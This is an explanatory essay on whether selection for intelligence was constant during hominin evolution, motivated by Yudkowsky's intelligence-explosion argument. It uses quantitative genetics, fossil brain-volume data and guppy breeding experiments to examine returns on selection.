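# Was selection for intelligence constant during human evolution?

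## The argument that relies on steady selection

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and nearly all of the difference arose within the last few million years. Most explanations of that growth appeal to natural selection, the process by which inherited traits spread because their carriers leave more offspring. The strength of selection for intelligence depends on how many more offspring cleverer individuals leave than the rest. That strength can change over time, and whether it did among the hominins (the members of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage, called "hominids" in older texts) is a question for people who study fossils, genomes and early human behaviour.

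The answer also matters to some writers on artificial intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine clever enough to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine builds a cleverer one. The explosion would stall if each improvement made the next one so much harder that it cancelled the advantage of being cleverer. Human evolution is the only known case in which minds went from ape level to human level, so it seems a sensible place to look for this effect. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky examined it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and found no sign of steeply growing difficulty.

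In its simplest form the inference runs like this:

1. Hominin cognition improved at a steady or rising pace.
2. Natural selection favoured better cognition with roughly constant force the whole time.
3. So each improvement did not cost much more selection than the one before it.
4. So a mind that improves itself need not stall.

Natural selection acts on brains from outside, and it does not speed up as they become more intelligent. Suppose a constant push from selection adds *m* units of cognition per period, so that the level after *t* periods is *y* = *mt*, a straight line. Now suppose the mind improves itself, with a push proportional to its own level. The rate of progress becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and growth is exponential. Yudkowsky calls this "folding in" the curve. The result depends on how much improvement each unit of push produces. If that amount is inversely proportional to the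 level already reached, the self-improving mind advances only in a straight line, and if it shrinks faster than that, progress slows down. The argument uses human evolution as evidence of which case holds.

Yudkowsky's shortest version of the evidence is that the evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the evolution from *Australopithecus* (small-brained upright apes of Africa) to *Homo erectus*. He calls this "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, which is fair, since elapsed time measures how hard an improvement was to evolve only if selection was equally strong throughout.

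### What Yudkowsky wrote about constant selection

The premise of constant selection appears most openly in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky wanted to explain how a steady process could open so wide a gap between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that natural selection kept a constant pace, and that progress accelerated because hominins happened to be near an easy improvement that led to another easy improvement. As he puts it, "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs".

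But earlier in the same post Yudkowsky guesses at what the stairs were, though he warns that the guess is hard to check against fossils. He suggests that apes that modelled one another's minds became better at modelling their own, which supported recursion (the nesting of one thought or phrase inside another). Recursion enabled language, and language gave rise to politics. Politics then "increased the selection pressure for outwitting", which led to a preference for witty mates. So at least one of his proposed stairs is an increase in selection for intelligence.

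The two statements are consistent only if they concern different quantities. Natural selection as a whole might work at a constant rate, with the same overall differences in reproduction in each generation, while more of those differences come to depend on brains and fewer on teeth or resistance to disease. The inference about self-improving minds depends on how much selection acted on cognition, and nobody can work that out from a constant total.

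Yudkowsky's 2013 report distinguishes a constant evolutionary process from constant selection for intelligence, but only in section 3.6. Earlier in section 3, he refers to "a steady pressure from natural selection" and describes intelligence as rising in a straight line, or moderately faster, as selection accumulated. In support, he observes that evolution's character as a process was essentially constant over the history of mammals, with no innovation comparable to the origin of sexual reproduction. This observation is about how evolution works and leaves open which traits were being selected. In section 3.6, he considers what would follow if brains had come under a thousand times as much selection since *Homo erectus*.

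Yudkowsky concedes in his reply that, although mathematics limits the total selection a species can undergo, selection can shift from one trait to another, and that in hominin evolution this "has almost certainly been the case". A contest between two humans is much more likely to depend on brains than a contest between two scorpions, where armour may decide the outcome. The more interesting the things hominins did with their brains, the more their competition would have depended on cognition.

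Yudkowsky thinks it extremely plausible that selection on hominin brains intensified greatly, so he does not hold the premise of constant selection. He defends the conclusion about returns on other grounds, chiefly that mutations with very small advantages would seldom have spread at all. The premise is still worth testing because, if it were roughly true, the conclusion would follow from the pace of evolution with little further argument. The further the premise is from the truth, the more the conclusion depends on those other grounds.

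### Progress over time and progress per unit of selection

A toy graph with invented numbers shows the difference. It plots cognition against time, with cognition rising by 10 points in each of four equal periods. The line is straight, so improvement does not seem to get harder.

If the graph's horizontal axis shows cumulative selection instead of time, the shape of the line depends on whether selection was constant. If selection was one unit in every period, the four gains fall at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the line is still straight. If selection doubled each period, from 1 unit to 2, then 4, then 8, the same four gains fall at 1, 3, 7 and 15, and the line flattens. In that case, the first 10 points took one unit of selection and the last 10 took eight. Returns fell steeply, but progress looked steady over time because selection kept increasing.

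Strengthening selection can also make gains accelerate, even if no improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose selection again runs 1, 2, 4, 8, but the gains now double too, to 10, 20, 40 and 80 points. The curve bends sharply upward when plotted against time, but it is a straight line when plotted against total selection, because each unit of selection adds 10 points. Yudkowsky accepts that this may have happened in hominins. Brain size seems to have grown moderately faster than a straight line, and stronger selection could account for all of the acceleration.

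In these examples, returns are the gain per unit of selection, which equals the speed of progress divided by the strength of selection. If brains came to improve twice as fast while selection on them became three times as strong, returns fell by a third. If selection were constant, returns would rise and fall in proportion to the speed of progress, so dated fossils would be enough to infer the trend. If selection varied, we would also need to know how its strength changed over time, which dated fossils alone don't show.

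### The hominin timeline

Yudkowsky raises another objection to the comparison of *Australopithecus*, *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. The lengths of the gaps between these three named markers mean little unless each gap contained a similar amount of cognitive improvement. He answers, in what he admits is hand-waving, that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes seem to have progressed at a steady rate or a little faster.

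The timeline begins with the split from the chimpanzee lineage, which *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The archaeologist John Gowlett, in *The whole story of human evolution*, thinks the lineages were probably already diverging 8 million years ago. The disagreement affects the status of *Sahelanthropus*, a 7-million-year-old fossil ape from Chad. Many researchers count it as the oldest hominin, but on the genome dates it is older than the split. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give dates and average brain volumes, measured as the space inside the skull, for the species that followed. A living chimpanzee averages 405 cubic centimetres.

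| Hominin | Approximate dates | Mean brain volume (cm³) | Number of skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* (early *Homo*) | just over 2 million to 1.5 million years ago | 609 | 6 |
| Early African *Homo erectus* (also called *Homo ergaster*) | just under 2 million to 1.5 million years ago | 825 | 4 |
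| *Homo erectus* in Java and China | 1.3 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | at least 175,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | from 230,000 years ago | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | more than 500 |

Several entries in the table are based on only a handful of skulls, and brain size can vary widely around a species' average. The Natural History Museum's *Homo erectus our ancient ancestor* gives *Homo erectus* a range of about 550 to 1,250 cubic centimetres, from the size of early *Homo* brains almost to the average for living humans. The genus *Homo* is also older than the table shows. Gowlett traces it through jaws and teeth to 2.8 million years ago, when its members were almost indistinguishable from australopithecines.

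The species in the table also did not each descend from the one above. Neanderthals were a side branch, and brains grew separately in Africa, Europe and eastern Asia. Some hominins' brains did not grow larger. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of around 512 cubic centimetres, when *Homo heidelbergensis* averaged more than twice that. The last line of the table shows a decrease instead of steady enlargement, with living people's brains about 11 percent smaller than those of Ice Age members of our species.

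Brain volume is only a proxy for cognition, because skulls do not preserve the density of neurons or their connections, and the body size needed to scale brain volume is usually unknown. Brain volume and cognition can also diverge, as when stone tools appeared before 2.8 million years ago without a matching increase in brain size.

With that caution, the volumes allow a rough check on Yudkowsky's comparison. Between *Australopithecus afarensis*, taken as about 3.5 million years old, and the early African *Homo erectus* skulls of about 1.6 million years ago, average brain volume rose by 379 cubic centimetres, or about 200 per million years. Between those skulls and the *Homo sapiens* of the late Ice Age, it rose by 674 in slightly less time, or more than 400 per million years. The rate in cubic centimetres more than doubled, but proportional growth hardly changed, since the average multiplied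 by 1.85 in the earlier period and by 1.82 in the later one. It is unclear which scale tracks cognition better, but neither shows brain growth slowing between these three points.

The growth in between was uneven, though. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, a re-evaluation of 193 fossils, shows only a very slow increase until about two million years ago, with volumes staying below or just above 500 cubic centimetres. Tattersall and colleagues find no consistent enlargement in Africa between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, then an apparent leap with *Homo heidelbergensis*. They may overstate how sharp the steps were, since they also say that nobody has properly sorted the African fossils of that period into species.

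A larger statistical study favours smoother, accelerating growth. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls and found that brains grew relative to body size within individual species, and did so faster in the more recent ones. This supports the premise that progress did not slow. They also take the differing trends as a sign that selection for larger brains varied in intensity between species and periods, which would count against the premise of constant selection. Their inference is reasonable, but a constant push would also produce acceleration if each improvement made the next one easier, as in the staircase of Yudkowsky's 2008 post. Skull volumes and dates cannot distinguish the two possibilities without an independent measure of the strength of selection.

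Even constant selection for larger brains would need explaining. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, point out that a selective problem of fixed size cannot explain why a trait keeps changing in one direction. If a bigger brain helps its owner solve a particular problem, then once brains are big enough to solve it, a still bigger one brings no further advantage but still needs more food. Brain size keeps increasing only if the problem grows too, for instance because the hominins' own responses keep making it harder. On this view, two million years of selection for larger brains, at whatever strength, implies that something in hominin life kept raising the demand for them.

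## What selection pressure means and how it can change

Biologists took their main measures of selection from livestock breeding. A farmer who wants woollier sheep breeds only from the woolliest part of the flock. If the flock averages 4 kilograms of wool and the chosen parents average 5, the selection differential, *S*, is 1 kilogram. The lambs get only part of that advantage, since some of their parents owed a thick fleece to good pasture. The part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit, as a fraction of all the variation, is the heritability, *h*². If it is 0.3, the lambs average 4.3 kilograms. Their gain of 0.3 kilograms is the response to selection, *R*, and the rule behind it is the breeder's equation:

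*R* = *h*²*S*

No breeder chose which hominins became parents, and natural selection seldom has a sharp cut-off. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, shows how to adapt the equation to the usual case, in which the expected number of offspring changes smoothly with the trait. The selection differential, *S*, is then the average trait value weighted by number of offspring, minus the unweighted average. Suppose four hominins score 8, 9, 11 and 12 on a cognitive test and leave 1, 2, 2 and 3 children. Their unweighted average is 10 and their weighted average is 10.5, so *S* is 0.5.

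Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The selection gradient, β, is the slope of the straight line that best fits relative fitness against test scores. It equals *S* divided by *P*, the total variance of the trait. The four scores have a variance of 2.5, so β is 0.2, and each extra point on the test goes with a rise in relative fitness of about 0.2. If the relationship is curved, β is roughly the curve's average slope across the population.

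Heritability is *V*/*P*, where *V* is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation that selection can act on. Putting this into the breeder's equation gives *R* = (*V*/*P*) × *S*, and since *S*/*P* is β, the total variance drops out:

*R* = *V*β

This is Lande's equation, named after the geneticist Russell Lande. If the test scores have a heritability of 0.4, then *V* is 1, and both equations predict that the next generation will score 0.2 points higher.

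The two forms give the same answer, but Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004) point out in *Comparing Strengths of Directional Selection* that only Lande's separates selection from the population's ability to respond to it. In their example, two populations have the same gradient, 0.1, so selection is equally strong in both. They also have the same non-inherited variance, 10, but their additive variances are 10 and 5. The selection differentials still differ, at 2 and 1.5, because *S* grows with the total variance. Measuring selection in standard deviations does not remove the discrepancy.

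In his argument about intensifying selection, Yudkowsky writes that more variance in a trait that covaries with fitness automatically implies more selective pressure on it. More variance does increase the selection differential if the gradient stays the same, but it doesn't automatically increase the gradient, which depends on how much an extra unit of cognition helps, regardless of how many clever and dull individuals there are. The gradient is the better meaning of "selection pressure" for the question of returns, because extra variance is part of what turns a given pressure into progress.

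### Equal change from unequal selection

A population with an additive variance of 1 and a selection gradient of 0.1 improves by 0.1 units per generation. One with an additive variance of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2 improves at the same rate. Their fossils would look the same even though selection was twice as strong in the second population, so equal rates of change do not prove that selection was equally strong.

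In Lande's equation, the return on selection, or progress per unit of selection, is *V*, the heritable variation in a trait. If returns on selection for cognition fell, *V* for cognition would shrink. But *V* can also shrink because a population is small, since small populations lose variation by chance and have fewer new mutations to replace it.

No one can measure *V* for cognition in an extinct species. Researchers who estimate past gradients from fossils usually divide the observed change by the variation in a living species. If they use the same value for variation throughout, they are assuming that returns were constant, so the estimated gradients cannot be used to test whether returns fell.

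Whether selection was constant also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose each extra cubic centimetre of brain raises relative fitness by 0.001. For a hominin with a brain of 450 cubic centimetres, a brain 10 percent bigger adds 4.5 percent to fitness. At 1,350 cubic centimetres, 10 percent more brain adds 13.5 percent. Selection per cubic centimetre is the same in both cases, but selection per percentage increase in brain size has tripled. Hereford and colleagues prefer the proportional scale, partly because it has a benchmark. A gradient of 1 means that a 1 percent increase in the trait raises fitness by 1 percent, which is strong selection. The proportional scale works only for traits with a true zero, which brain volume has and cognitive test scores do not. "Constant selection on cognition" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the units.

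Measurements of selection are uncertain even in living animals. Hereford and colleagues collected 38 studies of wild populations and found a median proportional gradient of 0.54 where researchers had measured several traits together, or 0.31 after a correction for bias. They thought selection this strong could not be typical of all traits. One likely cause of the high estimates is the environment, since an animal in a good territory may be both larger and more fertile without its size causing its fertility.

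### How selection on one trait moves another

Many genes affect more than one trait. The additive genetic covariance, *C*, measures how far inherited differences in two traits go together. With brains and bodies as the two traits, Lande's equation becomes:

change in brain = *V*(brain) × β(brain) + *C* × β(body)

change in body = *C* × β(brain) + *V*(body) × β(body)

Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5. If selection favours larger brains with a gradient of 0.1 and does not act on body size, brain size increases by 0.1 and body size by 0.05. Body size stays the same only if selection also acts against large bodies, with a gradient of −0.05, which reduces the increase in brain size to 0.075. If selection instead acts only on body size, favouring larger bodies with a gradient of 0.2, brain size still increases by 0.1, as much as when selection acted only on brain size.

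In *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, Grabowski (2016) applied this reasoning to hominins and concluded that selection for larger brains also increased body size, and perhaps caused all of the increase at the origin of *Homo erectus*. The method assigns selection correctly only among the traits it includes. In a comment published with the paper, Bárbara Costa, Daniela Rossoni and Gabriel Marroig noted that it leaves out the pelvis and the long bones, which selection for upright walking may have shaped. If such traits share genes with brain or body size, some of the selection attributed to brains may have acted on those traits instead.

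Brains may have grown without direct selection on brain size. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) built a computer model in which fitness depends directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, a measure of fertility. Brains still evolve to human size in the model because development links larger brains to more follicles later in life. This shows that such growth is possible under the model's assumptions, which include females that reproduce by cloning. An increase in skull size over time is therefore not enough to infer a selection gradient on brain size, let alone on cognition.

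### Four things that could stay constant

People who call selection constant may mean that it kept working by the same rules, that the total amount of selection stayed the same, that the gradient on cognition stayed the same, or that selection kept favouring the same mental skills. One of these can be true while the others are false.

Selection on a trait can change in any way while the rules of evolution stay the same. If a farmer breeds sheep for wool for twenty years and for meat for the next twenty, direct selection on wool stops halfway, even though heredity and mutation work the same way and the breeder's equation holds throughout. Yudkowsky's observation that evolution worked in essentially the same way throughout the history of mammals shows that the rules stayed constant, but not that selection for intelligence did.

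The total strength of selection can stay constant while selection shifts greatly between traits. In a hypothetical species, three out of five young die before breeding in every generation. At first the survivors are mostly those with the strongest teeth, because the food is tough and they fight by biting. Later the species starts cracking its food with stones and winning fights through alliances, and the survivors are mostly the cleverest. Mortality has not changed, but the selection gradient on teeth has collapsed and the gradient on cognition has risen.

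The inference about self-improving minds requires a constant selection gradient on cognition, but total selection can vary. For example, an epidemic could double total selection by adding heavy selection for disease resistance. The gradient on cognition would stay the same if each extra unit of cognition still led to the same proportional gain in offspring.

The selection gradient can stay constant while the skills being selected change. Selection might favour remembering where food is for a million years and then outwitting companions for the next million, with the same gradient on a general score of cognition in both periods. Progress in each skill might slow as the easy improvements run out. But the general score could still climb at a fairly steady rate, because the second skill would have its own easy improvements to come. Falling returns in each skill would then look like constant returns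 overall. Conversely, selection might favour a single skill throughout but with growing strength, as when better liars make it more useful to detect lies.

### A fixed total and a growing share

Selection requires differences in survival or fertility, and a species can sustain only limited differences. Svensson (2023) notes in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* that a population dies out if deaths due to selection keep exceeding what births can replace. Hominins had few young, so this limit was tighter for them than for fish or insects.

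The variance in relative fitness, called the opportunity for selection (*I*), limits how far selection can shift a trait's average within a generation. *The opportunity for selection* (Reed, Visser and Waples, 2023) explains that the maximum shift is √*I* standard deviations. The shift equals √*I* multiplied by the correlation between the trait and fitness, and a correlation cannot be greater than 1. The shift would reach the maximum only if the trait determined fitness completely, with no role for luck or any other trait.

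Biologists can also measure how much of the opportunity for selection falls on one trait. Moorad and Wade (2013) showed in *Selection gradients, the opportunity for selection, and the coefficient of determination* that a trait's portion is its gradient multiplied by its selection differential. Suppose that, in the species that moves from teeth to cognition, the two traits vary independently and are measured in standard deviations, so that each trait's gradient equals its differential. At first the gradient is 0.3 on teeth and 0.1 on cognition, so their portions are 0.09 and 0.01. If the gradients later swap, the portions still add up to 0.10, but the gradient on cognition triples.

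An example from Reed and colleagues suggests how much room there was for such shifts. They calculate an opportunity for selection of 3.33 from typical published figures, and assume that selection shifts each of ten independent traits by 0.16 standard deviations per generation. Together the ten traits account for only about 8 percent of the variance in fitness, and chance accounts for the rest. If all the selection on the ten moved onto cognition, cognition's share of the variance would grow tenfold, but the selection gradient on it would grow only about threefold, because the share depends on the square of the gradient.

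With these figures, the ceiling for any one trait is about 1.8 standard deviations per generation, roughly eleven times the starting value of 0.16. If variation in cognition stayed about the same, selection on brains could have undergone the thousandfold increase that Yudkowsky considers only if it started below 0.002, which is almost no selection. A threefold or fivefold increase does not require selection to have started so weak.

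### Benefits, costs and generations

The selection gradient on brain size measures how much a slightly larger brain helps reproductive success, minus how much it harms it. A larger brain needs more energy. Grabowski reports that an adult human's brain uses around 20 percent of the body's resting energy, compared with 9 percent or less in other adult primates. In humans, the share is just over half in infancy and peaks at about two thirds in childhood. Children's bodies grow slowly while their brains use the most energy, so parents have to feed each child for longer. A large head also makes birth more dangerous.

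The net gradient is the difference between two larger quantities, so a small change in either can alter it a great deal. For example, an extra unit of brain might raise fitness by 0.12 through greater intelligence and lower it by 0.10 in other ways, for a net gradient of 0.02. If cooking or better hunting reduces the loss to 0.08, the net gradient doubles. If the loss rises to 0.12, the net gradient falls to zero and brains stop growing. Intelligence is equally useful in all three cases. The long stretch without consistent brain growth in Africa after two million years ago is therefore weak evidence that intelligence had stopped being useful.

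These drawbacks come more from brain tissue than from cognition. A change in wiring that improved reasoning without adding neurons would avoid most of them. Selection could therefore keep improving cognition while the net selection gradient on brain volume was zero, and skulls would not show the improvement.

The measured selection pressure on a trait also depends on which other traits are held equal. If a calculation treats fertility as a separate trait, the energy that a brain diverts from reproduction is counted as lower fertility, and the brain itself seems to have no effect on fitness. In González-Forero's model, for example, brains use energy at realistic rates, but *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes brain size as selectively neutral because it has no direct effect on fitness. When comparing explanations for larger brains, it is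 better to count the brain's energy use, and the difficult births and slow growth it causes, as effects of the brain, even when they reduce fitness through another trait.

Lande's equation measures time in generations, whereas the fossil timeline is in years. González-Forero converts between them using a generation time of 23 years for human females, but hominin generations probably lengthened as brains grew, so no single figure is likely to fit the whole period. Chimpanzees reach adult brain size between the ages of two and five, according to estimates collected by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles. Older studies put the age for humans at five to seven, and brain scans put it at about twelve.

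If human generations lengthened from 20 years to 25, the number of generations in a million years fell from 50,000 to 40,000. Constant selection per generation would then have produced 20 percent less progress per million years, even if returns had not changed. Steady progress per year would instead have required 25 percent more progress per generation, through a steeper selection gradient or more heritable variation. Yudkowsky's comparison of *Australopithecus*, *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* uses years, so it slightly understates the progress per generation in the later periods.

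### Four possible time courses

Selection on cognition cannot have been exactly the same in every generation. Svensson describes Lande and Stevan Arnold's proposal that most selection may come in short bursts of high mortality, separated by quiet periods in which the population recovers. A time course of selection is therefore an average over many thousands of years. Four shapes cover most of the time courses that explanations of human brain growth predict. This table illustrates them with invented gradients for four periods of equal length.

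| Time course | Gradient in each period | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | Demands on the mind that grow at a steady rate |
| Stepped | 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 | A lasting change in diet, climate or tools |
| Rising by feedback | 0.01, 0.03, 0.09, 0.27 | Rivals or companions who become cleverer too |
| Rising, then falling | 0.04, 0.10, 0.20, 0.06 | Benefits that level off, or costs that catch up |

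The gradients in every row add up to 0.40. If heritable variation stayed the same and the periods had equal numbers of generations, all four histories would start and end with the same levels of cognition, and we could distinguish them only by the levels in between. If the amount of variation also changed, even a complete series of skulls might not be enough to tell them apart.

If fitness peaks at some level of cognition, beyond which the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, the selection gradient is steep when the population is far below the peak and shrinks as it gets closer. The gradient stays constant only if the peak keeps moving away as fast as the population approaches it. This fits Ben-Dor and Barkai's point that a problem of fixed size cannot drive growth forever. For the same reason, a single sudden change in climate or diet causes a burst of selection that fades as the population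 adapts. A lasting increase in selection requires the peak to start moving faster and to keep doing so.

If feedback makes the selection gradient proportional to the level of cognition already reached, *y*, so that β = *cy* for some constant *c*, Lande's equation gives a rate of progress of *Vcy*, and cognition grows exponentially while *V* stays constant. Yudkowsky's equation for a self-improving mind has the same form, although in hominins the feedback would have come from competition between individuals, not from a mind redesigning itself. His step of "folding in" the curve adds feedback to the progress made under constant outside pressure. If selection on hominins already grew with their cognition, the fossil record includes feedback from the start. Progress would then have to be plotted against cumulative selection, which removes that feedback, before the curve could be folded in.

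The fossils are consistent with this possibility but don't confirm it. Average brain size grew by nearly the same factor from *Australopithecus afarensis* to early *Homo erectus* as from early *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. The factor is a little over 1.8 using the skull volumes of Tattersall and colleagues, and about 1.7 using Grabowski's brain masses. Feedback with constant *V* predicts steady proportional growth for a trait measured in cubic centimetres. But a constant selection gradient per cubic centimetre would produce the same growth if heritable variation in brain volume increased in proportion to the volume.

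If the selection gradient on brain volume rises and then falls, it can drop below zero. Brains then shrink, as they seem to have done since the Ice Age. A negative gradient would not mean that selection had turned against intelligence, because selection could also favor smaller brains that worked as well but used less energy.

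## What fossil skulls show about the strength of selection

The human brain grew a great deal, but so slowly that very weak selection could have produced the change. In the 1970s Lande developed a method for estimating the minimum selection needed to produce a fossil trend. The method expresses the change in standard deviations, spreads it evenly over the generations, and calculates the weakest steady selection that could have caused it.

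Brain volume has roughly tripled in the 3 million years since *Australopithecus afarensis*. At 25 years each, that is 120,000 generations. Brain sizes within a population have a standard deviation of about 10 percent of the average, a figure that Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, takes from two samples with more than 2,500 people between them. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal proportions, tripling is a change of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). Dividing by 0.10 gives 11 standard deviations. If the heritability of brain size was 0.5, the response and the selection differential in each generation were:

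*R* = 11 / 120,000 ≈ 0.00009 standard deviations

*S* = *R* / *h*² ≈ 0.00018 standard deviations

For a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres, this response is less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. A breeder could achieve it by truncation selection, which means letting no individual below a cut-off reproduce. The cut-off would be 3.9 standard deviations below the average, and only about one individual in 23,000 falls that low. One hominin in every 23,000 dying childless in each generation because of a small brain would therefore have been enough to triple brain size.

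The matching selection gradient is 0.0018 on the proportional scale, so a brain 1 percent larger raised relative fitness by 0.0018 percent. The typical gradient that Hereford and colleagues found in living wild populations, after correcting for bias, was about 170 times as large.

The inputs to this estimate are rough. Schoenemann's *Hominid Brain Evolution* (2013) lists four adult skulls of *Australopithecus afarensis* with volumes of 387, 400, 492 and 550 cubic centimetres. Their standard deviation is about 17 percent of their average, rather than the assumed 10 percent. If early hominins varied that much, the tripling of brain volume was a change of only 6.5 standard deviations, and the average selection differential falls to about 0.00011. A lower heritability would raise it, but no plausible inputs would make the average selection strong.

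Selection this weak is hard to distinguish from chance. A population's average drifts a little in every generation because the parents carry only a small sample of the available genes. In a breeding population of 10,000 with the same heritability, chance would typically move average brain size by about 2.4 standard deviations in either direction over 120,000 generations. Without selection, a rise of 11 standard deviations is very unlikely unless the breeding population stayed below about 2,000.

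The average is low enough that selection could have risen a thousandfold, as Yudkowsky considers, but only for a short time. That would raise the selection differential to 0.18 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, net selection that strong would triple brain size in about 120 generations, or 3,000 years, and nothing in the fossil record grew that fast for that long. If selection for intelligence did rise a thousandfold and stayed that high, something must have stopped most of it from enlarging the brain.

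### What the average hides

The figure of 0.00018 is the net selection on brain size, after selection in opposite directions cancelled out. Suppose selection favoured larger brains in 501 of every thousand generations and smaller ones in the other 499, with a differential of 0.1 standard deviations each time. The average would be 0.0002, slightly more than hominins needed, although selection in any one generation was 500 times as strong. The advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain can also cancel within a single generation.

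Gingerich tried to estimate the change from one generation to the next. He combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls, calculated the rate of change between every pair of dates, and found that rates were higher over shorter intervals. Extrapolating to a single generation gave a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations, almost exactly the median in 814 field measurements of living species. The long-term rate in the same series is about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, more than a thousand times lower.

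If the steps were really that large, most of them must have cancelled out. Random steps of 0.15 standard deviations per generation would carry a population about 52 standard deviations from its starting point in 120,000 generations, but hominin brain size moved only about 11. Something kept pulling it back, most likely selection against brains that were too large or too small for the conditions of the time. If so, the slow rise in the fossils shows how fast the best brain size changed, but little about how strongly selection acted against departures from it.

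However, the size of the steps is doubtful, because many dates have only one or two skulls, and ordinary differences in brain size between individuals then look like rapid evolution. When Gingerich averaged the skulls within blocks of 100,000 years, the estimated step fell from 0.15 to 0.009, and light smoothing reduced it to 0.003. Averaging removes noise, but it would also remove any real ups and downs, so the skulls cannot show how much selection cancelled out.

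Experiments on guppies give a better idea of what strong selection can do. Brains can only be weighed after death, so the researchers let pairs of fish breed before killing and dissecting them. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the selection design, which started with three groups of 75 pairs. The researchers founded two lines from each group, one from the offspring of the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body length and one from the offspring of the quarter with the smallest. They continued with the 30 most extreme pairs in each later generation.

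The large-brained and small-brained lines of fish differed by 9 percent in relative brain size after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. If each line accounted for half the difference, relative brain size changed by roughly 2 percent per generation, more than 2,000 times the average hominin rate. At that pace, a hominin brain would triple in size in about 50 generations.

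The difference in brain size between the guppy lines grew by 4.5 percentage points per generation at first and by about 2 later on, although selection stayed strong throughout. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6 percent in the fourth generation, and *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports 15.4 percent in the fifth, with 11.9 percent more neurons. The response to selection looks like it weakened, but the fifth-generation figure is uncertain because an unpublished estimate for the same generation is only 12.5 percent. The early response also drew on genetic differences already present in the fish. Hominins had thousands of generations in which new mutations could replace such differences, so a slowdown over five generations of guppies is a poor guide to how hominins responded to selection.

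It is also not settled how much cognition the fish gained. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues found that large-brained females did better in a learning task, but Healy and Rowe doubted their interpretation. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defended the finding. In a later test where the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict how the fish learned.

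### Growth within species

Püschel and colleagues make the most direct fossil case against constant selection. They combined data from 285 skulls spanning about 7 million years with 431 body mass estimates to test whether brain size increased within species or only from one species to the next.

To separate brain growth within species from differences between earlier and later species, the researchers split each skull's age into the average age of its species and the skull's distance from that average. If later species had larger brains but brain size stayed the same within each species, the species average would predict brain size and the distance from it would not. They split body mass in the same way. Because the hominin family tree, the dates and some species names are disputed, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 possible trees and 1,000 versions of the data.

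Within a species, more recent skulls held larger brains. Across species, how long ago a species lived, on average, had no significant association with its brain size once the analysis accounted for body mass. Species with larger bodies had larger brains, but larger individuals within a species did not. Püschel and colleagues infer that brains grew relative to bodies within each species, and that new species kept the gains because brains and bodies grew together when lineages split. The number of splits leading to a species did not predict its brain size, which is evidence against the idea that brains grew mainly in short bursts when new species formed.

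Brain size also grew faster in later species. It grew slowly in *Australopithecus africanus*, a South African species from between 3 and 2 million years ago, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. The correlation between how recent a species was and how fast its brain size grew is 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues say this challenges the view that "a single long-term, global, and constant low-level directional selective pressure" drove brain growth. They think the acceleration fits feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language.

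If the measurements are sound, the different slopes rule out a single common trend. Selection could still have been equally strong in every species, because a constant gradient produces a steeper slope in a species with more heritable variation. This is a serious alternative, since the later species spread over several continents and larger populations can hold more variation. Constant selection would then have produced rising returns, as in Yudkowsky's staircase.

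The slopes themselves are also in doubt because 184 of the 285 skulls had no body mass estimate of their own. Püschel and colleagues gave each of these a value drawn at random from the range for its species or, in the better-known species, from skeletons of similar age and region. Random values hide any real link between brain and body size within a species, so growth in bodies could account for some of the growth in brains. This is less worrying because another way of filling the gaps gave the same results, and living apes and monkeys also show only a weak link between brain and body size within species.

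The time each species covers is a larger problem. In Gingerich's series, measured rates of change fall roughly in proportion to the interval raised to the power 0.7. If the same rule holds within species, one that left skulls over 200,000 years will show change about 3.6 times as fast as one that left skulls over 1.2 million years, even if selection was equally strong in both. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* cover short periods, while *Homo erectus* lasted more than a million years. The effect exaggerates shrinkage as much as growth, so it does not explain why brains grew in all the late species. The evidence for that growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it accelerated. The published plot of slopes against time also includes only the eight species with more than ten skulls, and two of them belong to *Paranthropus*, a side branch with massive jaws.

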